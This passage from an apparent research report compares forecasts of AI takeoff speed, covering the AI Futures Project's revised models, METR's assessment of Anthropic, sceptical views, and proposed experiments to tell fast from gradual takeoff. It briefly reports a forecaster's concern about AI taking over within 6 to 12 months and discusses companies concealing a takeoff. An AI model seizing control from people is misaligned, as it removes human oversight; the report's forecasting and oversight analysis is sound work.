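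This experience partly overstates the problem, because a doubling of the pace is much harder to see than a takeoff. Ten years' worth of progress in a few months would be obvious in any model the company released. But the company might not release one, because its most capable AI would be worth more as a researcher than as a product, and releasing it would show rivals what was possible. If the company had already bought enough chips, it could keep selling an older model and use the rest of its computing power for research.

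How long a takeoff could stay hidden depends mainly on what it needs. A company could probably conceal a software-only feedback loop for a few months, although rumours would spread. It could not conceal one that needs ten times as many chips, because building the data centres takes longer than a few months and involves too many suppliers. An outsider who sees no signs can therefore be fairly confident that no takeoff requiring that much hardware is far advanced, but has much less reason to rule out an early takeoff inside a single company.

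Embedded assessors would probably be the first outsiders to know, and when the public found out would then depend on how soon the assessors could publish. If lawyers took three weeks to review redactions, the delay would matter little in a takeoff that lasted three years, but it would take up about a third of one that lasted two months.

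## What forecasters expect

Forecasters use growth models, benchmark trends and reports from AI companies to estimate dates and probabilities. The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed takeoff forecasts, and it updated them three times between December 2025 and November 2026. Its dates for automated research moved years earlier, but its expectations for what happens afterwards still depend largely on judgement.

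### How the AI Futures Model works

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* simulates a leading AI company many times, with different assumptions each time. In the December 2025 version, each simulation had three stages:

1. The company automates coding. The model extends METR's trend in time horizons until AI can handle tasks long enough to replace the coding staff. It allows for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for doublings that get easier.
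2. The company automates research judgement. Because chips limit the gains from faster coding, the pace depends mostly on how quickly AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher.
3. AI does all the research. Better taste brings more progress per experiment, including further progress in taste, while new ideas get harder to find.

In the third stage, if only taste improves, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last under the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors. If the first doubling takes a month, ten take about 26 months. In the group's previous model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, so ten would take just over three months. Doublings got shorter in 38% of the new model's simulations. Takeoff can be quick even when doublings don't get shorter, because more chips also speed it up.

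Some inputs, such as the time-horizon trend, come from data. The authors chose others by intuition, including the horizon an AI needs before it can replace all coders. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or the horizon would have to be 100 years. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from one month to 100 years would take almost three and a half years. The authors also describe their conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough, although their takeoff forecast depends on it.

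They then adjust the results by hand. Lifland raised the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year from 26% to 30%, and in under three years from 43% to 60%. His main reason was that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and manufacturing. Kokotajlo trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of dates. He expected little evidence about takeoff speed over the following year, and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the inputs.

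### Four forecasts in eleven months

The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 50% chance that AI would have automated coding. The November forecast is for full research automation, a later milestone.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 | A new model in which AI helps research less before it automates coding |
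| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods using coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Research probably automated in 2027 | Research probably automated in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The December model gave dates three to five years later than its predecessor, mostly because of modeling changes rather than new evidence. The old version assumed that if AI doubled the research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever, which did not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

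In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their assumed doubling time for AI time horizons from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed to replace coders from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation, the shorter required horizon alone accounts for about six months of his total shift of roughly a year and a half towards an earlier date.

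Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. It assumes that the speed-up minus 1 (the excess) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human coders once the speed-up reached 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so a company could do without human coders in May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which Lifland and his coauthors derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be about six months earlier.

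The August model also included the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, so the forecast takeoff became slower, even though its expected start moved closer.

### Grading "AI 2027"

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which a company automates coding and then builds superintelligence, all within 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later.

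Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, with large differences between measures:

- The scenario had scores on a coding benchmark rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
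- Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace on the group's original graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace on a corrected one.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories, which gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%. By July 2026, they had raised their own estimate to about 75% because of new data.

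At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation assumes the takeoff would slow by the same factor as the years before it, but the graded predictions all concern 2025, when people still ran the research. Even years of accurate predictions about benchmarks and revenue would not guarantee that a scenario is right about how fast AI improves once it does the research itself.

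### The November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared on 5 November. Five days later, Kokotajlo's group published an update in which every author expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could carry on AI research alone, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When the team kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's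 help grew less steeply in those simulations.

Several simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extended the recent pace of progress in a straight line, and another extended Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI performs. Much of the data behind these methods comes from one company, which makes their rough agreement less reassuring.

The size of the revision shows how little direct evidence the earlier forecasts had. They drew on task lengths, revenue and people's opinions of their own productivity, but no outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up a company's overall progress. The first such estimate outweighed all the other evidence. A large response to the first good measurement of an important quantity can be reasonable, but this measurement was rough. METR considered any factor from 1.3 to 3 plausible for the overall acceleration, and only guessed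 at how much of it was due to AI.

The paper also could not establish why its model had been wrong. Simulations that match one surprising number may do so for the wrong reasons, in which case their predictions about takeoff are unreliable too.

The assessment also affected other forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and sees a risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months. A takeover that soon would leave little time for the economic transformation Christiano had expected to come first.

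### Doubts about 2027

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people treat superintelligence that year as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also argues that many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since AI companies had already described a faster pace. Salvaggio (2026) is more sceptical in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointing to the redactions and to Anthropic's planned share sale, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

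Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields, which could take a long time to collect. METR studied only progress towards automated research, so its findings should not persuade anyone who expects a barrier beyond that. The objection is strong because Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will complete that step before 2028, and their model covers the step with the conversion they call very rough.

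Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as Anthropic's staff say it does. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to give up 91% of its computing power for experiments to keep its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to use the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2, which implies a labour uplift of only about 1.3. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the estimate leaves out whatever help it gave. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is probably higher.

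*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that companies may need ever more automation just to maintain the current pace, because research is getting harder. In that case, a rising share of automated work would not be a sign of takeoff. Naam argues along similar lines and doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would cause a runaway explosion.

### AI as normal technology

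The best-known forecast of slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They expect slower change than Christiano's gradual view, in which the world economy eventually doubles within a year.

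Narayanan applied the argument to automated research in a comment on Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI does. He expects no sudden change even if AI performs every task in a job. He argues that AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will still do the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to specify. He therefore expects their pace to limit the whole process.

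His main precedent is software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need programmers and release new versions only moderately faster. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could worsen this slowdown if researchers use similar models and end up with similar ideas.

The software precedent is good evidence about partial automation but weaker evidence about what happens when no human work remains, because Narayanan expects that some always will. In a 2025 debate summarised in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor argued that people would continue to monitor and check AI's work. Lifland replied that this stage would be brief, since AI would become better at checking too. They disagree about whether research will ever be fully automated and about what would follow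 if it were.

The normal-technology view also gives a reason for slow change after full automation. People and organisations need time to learn new skills and change how they work, however good the technology is. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement would probably be no exception. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and names recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still denies that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

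Slow adoption would delay AI's effects on the economy much more than it would delay progress inside an AI company. AI systems that do research could improve their successors without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Slow adoption would hold back AI progress only if AI has to learn from real-world use. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the original essay, raises that possibility by asking whether anyone can develop general AI in isolation from the real world.

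### METR's pilot study

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) about a sudden acceleration of AI research. The participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the old pace.

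| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Many participants already expected AI to do very well on day-long research tasks by 2027, so results on those tasks would have changed few minds. The experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

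The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites these results to show that experts disagree, but METR calls them only suggestive. The sample was small, some participants seem to have understood the questions differently, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. A threefold acceleration would also fit the gradual view, since the fast view predicts a far more abrupt takeoff.

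Forecasters in other surveys are similarly cautious. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence by 2050. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicts that the capacity of the largest data centres will grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. That is about 17% a year, which would make an intelligence explosion driven by new chips unlikely.

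Cautious forecasters have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to trust forecasts of early dates somewhat more, but nobody has a record of forecasting what happens after AI takes over AI research.

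The pilot's participants disagreed most about consequences. When they estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. People can therefore agree that AI will automate research in 2027 and that progress will then speed up, but still expect very different consequences.

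## Observations that would tell the views apart

Settling the dispute about takeoff requires observations that distinguish between the fast and gradual views, and people on both sides need to agree on those observations before the results come in. Better estimates of when AI will automate research are unlikely to settle it.

### Six tests

Two of the tests in the table come from named authors. The others are inferences from the growth models and from each side's predictions.

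| Observation | Fast view expects | Gradual view expects | Who could measure it, and when | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress multiplier while research compute grows at a constant rate | A leap to 30 or more within weeks | A climb, with months spent at 3, 5 and 10 | Companies and embedded assessors, now | Inferred |
| Time per doubling of software efficiency once human labour no longer matters | Days or weeks, and shrinking | Months, whether shrinking or growing | Companies and assessors, after full research automation | Based on a definition by Cunningham and colleagues |
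| Research output when AI labour rises 10- to 100-fold on fixed compute | Keeps rising | May level off | Companies, now | Proposed by Cunningham and colleagues |
| Last human steps in research | Disappear within weeks of each other | Disappear one by one over a year or more | Companies and assessors, from now until full automation | Inferred |
| Companies with different ratios of labour to compute | One pulls far ahead without having more chips | Progress follows computing power, and gaps stay modest | Outsiders roughly, assessors more precisely, now | Inferred |
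| AI passing the human range in many fields | Most fields within the same few months | Fields spread over years | Independent testers, during takeoff | Inferred |

Several of these tests measure the strength of the software feedback loop. The fast view depends on a strong loop, so evidence of a weak one would count heavily against it. Evidence of a strong loop would count less in its favor, because Christiano also expects AI to speed up AI research more and more.

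### The multiplier and the supply of chips

Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but Tadepalli's argument about research compute leaves it unclear how much of that speed-up is due to AI. A clean test needs a period in which research compute grows at a constant rate while AI keeps getting better. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals don't show how much of the computing power went to research. Anthropic has started to publish that breakdown, so a few years of its figures could identify suitable periods.

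A shortage of chips would be a better test. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. Chip supply could well slow, since local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If compute growth slowed but time horizons kept doubling at the old pace, AI's own research would be a likely reason.

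How long the multiplier stays at each level matters more for telling the fast and gradual views apart than how high it gets. If AI made a company's progress five to ten times as fast for a whole year, the company would be in an intermediate stage that the fast view leaves out. One impressive model would not be enough to establish the multiplier's level. Todd lists other possible causes of a sudden jump, including chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, and AI learning general agentic skills, which would speed up progress on benchmarks that test them.

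### Doublings of software efficiency

A company could test whether acceleration sustains itself, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, by keeping its chips fixed after fully automating research and timing each doubling of software efficiency. One simple measure is how long it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months.

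A measure based on such a small model could be misleading, because some improvements help only large models. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues describe algorithms that improve AI only up to a limit set by training compute, after which new algorithms add nothing until the company has more chips. They therefore want companies to report efficiency at several model sizes. Existing estimates are also poor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

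Companies can improve these figures before full automation. In 49% of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, software alone produces a self-sustaining acceleration. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether this happens, more than all the other inputs combined.

The length of the first doubling after automation matters as much as whether later ones get shorter. Suppose doublings took 12 months before automation, and research input then jumps tenfold. In the simplest growth model, the first doubling takes two to five weeks if the returns parameter *r* is 1.4, and about ten weeks if it is 0.7. Doublings that shrink from a year to ten months would show that the loop sustains itself, but the takeoff would be much slower than the fast view predicts.

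### The last human steps

According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its internal research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. An S-shaped curve through these two figures reaches 90% in January 2027. A straight line reaches only 51% by then, and 90% in September 2027. Two figures cannot establish either trend, but the next few should fit one much better than the other.

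A rising share of automated tasks does not show whether the hardest steps will be automated too. Narayanan points out that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. The fast view would gain support if that figure rose from near zero to near 100% within weeks and Anthropic then found, contrary to his forecast, that it no longer needed people.

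ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, calculates how much one slow step could matter. The model, adapted from the AI Futures Project's, splits research taste into two skills. One is judging which small-scale gains will carry over to large models, which AI can practise because a large training run gives a clear answer. The other is judging whether a gain on a benchmark makes the AI more useful, which is much harder to check. If AI learns both equally fast, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027. If the second skill improves at a sixth of that speed, it arrives in February 2029. These dates depend on assumed learning rates, but companies could measure the rates by comparing AI's judgements with those of researchers and recording which turn out to be right.

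Cunningham and colleagues cite early results from an Anthropic test of research decisions, in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. That looks like steady improvement, but the test doesn't show whether the model can set the direction of a whole research programme.

### Comparing companies and fields

If AI labour can replace experiments, a company with fewer chips should be able to keep up with rivals that have more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If Anthropic's lead over them grows as AI takes over research, that would suggest that chips limit progress. But developers with few chips can also learn from the leaders' models, which would shrink the lead even if AI labour could not replace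 experiments. AI labour also runs on chips, so a company with fewer chips has less of that labour too.

The best comparison would be between companies that have similar numbers of chips but divide them differently between running AI researchers and running experiments. If one company pulled years ahead of the others within a few months, that would be good evidence for the fast view. The difference between Anthropic's doubled pace and Google DeepMind's steady one is far too small to count as such evidence, and the two companies measured progress differently.

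Comparing progress across fields is a more direct test, because takeoff means passing the human level in all of them. The fields should be chosen beforehand and include some in which results are slow to check, such as drug development. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration confined to easily checked work more likely in the near term than a broad one. They describe a world where AI solves old puzzles in mathematics but makes slow progress in messier fields. Such a world would be consistent with both views for a while. If it lasted for years after full research automation, the fast view would be wrong.

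### Experiments that companies could run now

Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial of labour and computing power. In one possible design, inferred from the standard formula for combining the two, a company would match teams by skill and past results and assign them at random to four groups. One group would keep its usual resources, another would get ten times as much AI labour, a third ten times as much compute for experiments, and the fourth both. The extra AI labour would have to run on separate chips so that it doesn't use up the compute meant for experiments.

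| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 10 times the compute | The two gains multiplied | Output with 10 times both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 4.3 times | 19 times | 10 times |

If the group with both extra labour and extra compute gains more than the product of the gains from each alone, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of chips would hold back automated research. If it gains less, enough AI labour can make up for the shortage.

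The increases have to be large because research results vary so much. Suppose the output of otherwise identical teams typically differs by a factor of about 1.6. A company that doubled AI labour would then need more than 1,100 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 1. With ten times the labour it would need about 13, and with 100 times, two or three.

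The teams could compete to cut the computing power needed to reach a fixed score, which would make their results easy to compare. The company should then retest the best ideas on much larger models to address the objection that progress depends on large experiments. The experiment would also have to run for months, since extra labour may bring quick, easy gains that soon run out.

Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to research. They estimate a gain of 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at 15%. No realistic trial could distinguish those figures by comparing models one point apart, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Comparing models ten points apart would be far easier, because 9% per point compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15% to a fourfold one. About 14 teams per group would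 be enough under the same assumptions, but the trial would measure the average gain per point over that range and could miss a recent rise.

People would still direct the research in all these trials. A further experiment, also this report's own suggestion, would let AI choose the experiments in a random half of a company's projects and compare the results with the other half a few months later. Repeating this for other steps of the research would show which ones still need people.

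### How far one result should move a reader

Suppose a company gives some teams 100 times as much AI labour while keeping their experiment compute fixed. Everyone agrees beforehand that the trial counts as a success for labour if research output rises at least fivefold, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.8 or higher.

These probabilities are illustrative. If the fast view is right, the chance of such a gain might be 80%. It is below 100% because today's AI may be too weak to use the extra labour well, and because a fast takeoff could still happen with a moderate shortage of chips. If the gradual view is right, the chance might be 50%, since that view does not depend on whether the gain occurs.

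| Result | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the gradual view | Confidence in the fast view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rises at least fivefold | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Output rises less | 20% | 50% | 29% |

A large gain favours the fast view by a likelihood ratio of 8 to 5, and a small gain favours the gradual view by 5 to 2. Both results count for less if the trial is unreliable. If it gives the wrong answer one time in five, a reader who starts at 50% on the fast view would move to 58% after a reported large gain, or 39% after a reported small one.

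A second trial at the same company would add little, because it would share most of the first one's flaws. The 50% starting point is also a simplification. Someone who takes Narayanan's view seriously would need to include it as a third possibility, and a small gain might raise confidence in that view the most.

### Results that would embarrass each side

The strongest evidence against the fast view would be a long period of fully automated research. If AI did all of a leading company's research for a year, with no deliberate slowdown, and the company's models still lost to top experts in most fields, takeoff would already have lasted longer than the few months that the fast view allows. AI revenue of several trillion dollars before research was fully automated would also count against the fast view, since Yudkowsky thought that unlikely.

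We would have strong evidence against the gradual view if AI went from needing people for half of the research to outperforming experts everywhere in two months, while world output was still growing at about 3% a year. Christiano's own forecasts have moved towards very rapid progress, and Mowshowitz reports that he now wants a pause until researchers have made much more progress on alignment and security.

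If AI progress fizzled out after research was fully automated, that would refute the fast view. It would also count against Christiano's expectation that powerful AI eventually leads to explosive growth, though he could reasonably reply that new chips and investment might still produce that growth later.

### Changing the definitions afterwards

Either side could defend its view by choosing when takeoff began. A supporter of the fast view could date it from when the last human researcher left, and a supporter of the gradual view could date it from the first useful coding tools. The same events would then be counted as taking two months or five years. People could also disagree about whether AI had transformed the world before takeoff. One person might count Anthropic and OpenAI's $131 billion in annualised revenue as a transformation, and another might not.

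The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" varies even more. According to a METR research note, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people. A doubling of Anthropic's pace fits the broadest definition but does not show that either of the narrower ones is met.

A deliberate slowdown would give both sides another excuse for a failed prediction. Anthropic expects its published measures to shift if companies agree to slow down. Supporters of the fast view could then say that takeoff would otherwise have taken weeks, and the dates alone could not prove them wrong. Records of research input would help, because they would let researchers calculate how much progress each unit of research produced, even when companies did less of it.

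The remedy is to write down definitions of takeoff's start and end now. Takeoff could start, for example, when a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher by the AI Futures Project's latest definition, and end when AI beats top experts in 18 of 20 fields chosen beforehand. Growth in world output during the year before the start would measure how far weaker AI had already changed the economy. Other thresholds might work as well.

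People can also commit in advance to changing their minds if they see certain evidence. In his article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt stated how much sooner he would expect an Automated Coder if he became convinced that labour uplift had reached 4.

### Evidence that arrives too late

The most decisive observations come last. Suppose that six months after full research automation, AI still loses to top experts in most of the 20 fields. If the chance of this is 5% on the fast view and 70% on the gradual view, someone who started at even odds should then give the fast view about a 7% chance. That is a much larger change than any present experiment could justify, but the evidence would come too late to guide preparations for a fast takeoff, which might already be over by then.

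Doublings of software efficiency have the same problem. A company needs at least three doublings to see whether they are getting faster. With *r* at 1.4 and a tenfold jump in research input, three doublings take between one and three months, depending on how well researchers work in parallel. The whole accelerating series takes two to seven months, so about half that time would have passed before anyone could see a rough trend. Interpreting the data could take longer still. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

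*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports on a white paper by Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and others. They describe a scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks, and warn that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close." They want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated AI research, and to be able to slow or pause it.

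Early experiments are worth running, but they are unlikely to make such preparations unnecessary. With the error rate in the worked example, lowering the fast view's probability from 50% to below 10% would take five independent results against it. Someone who thinks a 10% chance justifies precautions should therefore take them regardless of the first trial's result.

A slowdown at the start of the automated regime would leave more time to use the evidence. In the growth model, what researchers learn about *r* depends on how many doublings they observe, and the speed of those doublings depends on how much research the company does. In the seven-month case, the third doubling ends after three months, with less than four months left. With only a third of the research input, it would end after nine months, with 11 left, and the company would have learned the same thing about *r* at the same level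 of software efficiency. But rivals would have to slow down too, or one of them might finish first.
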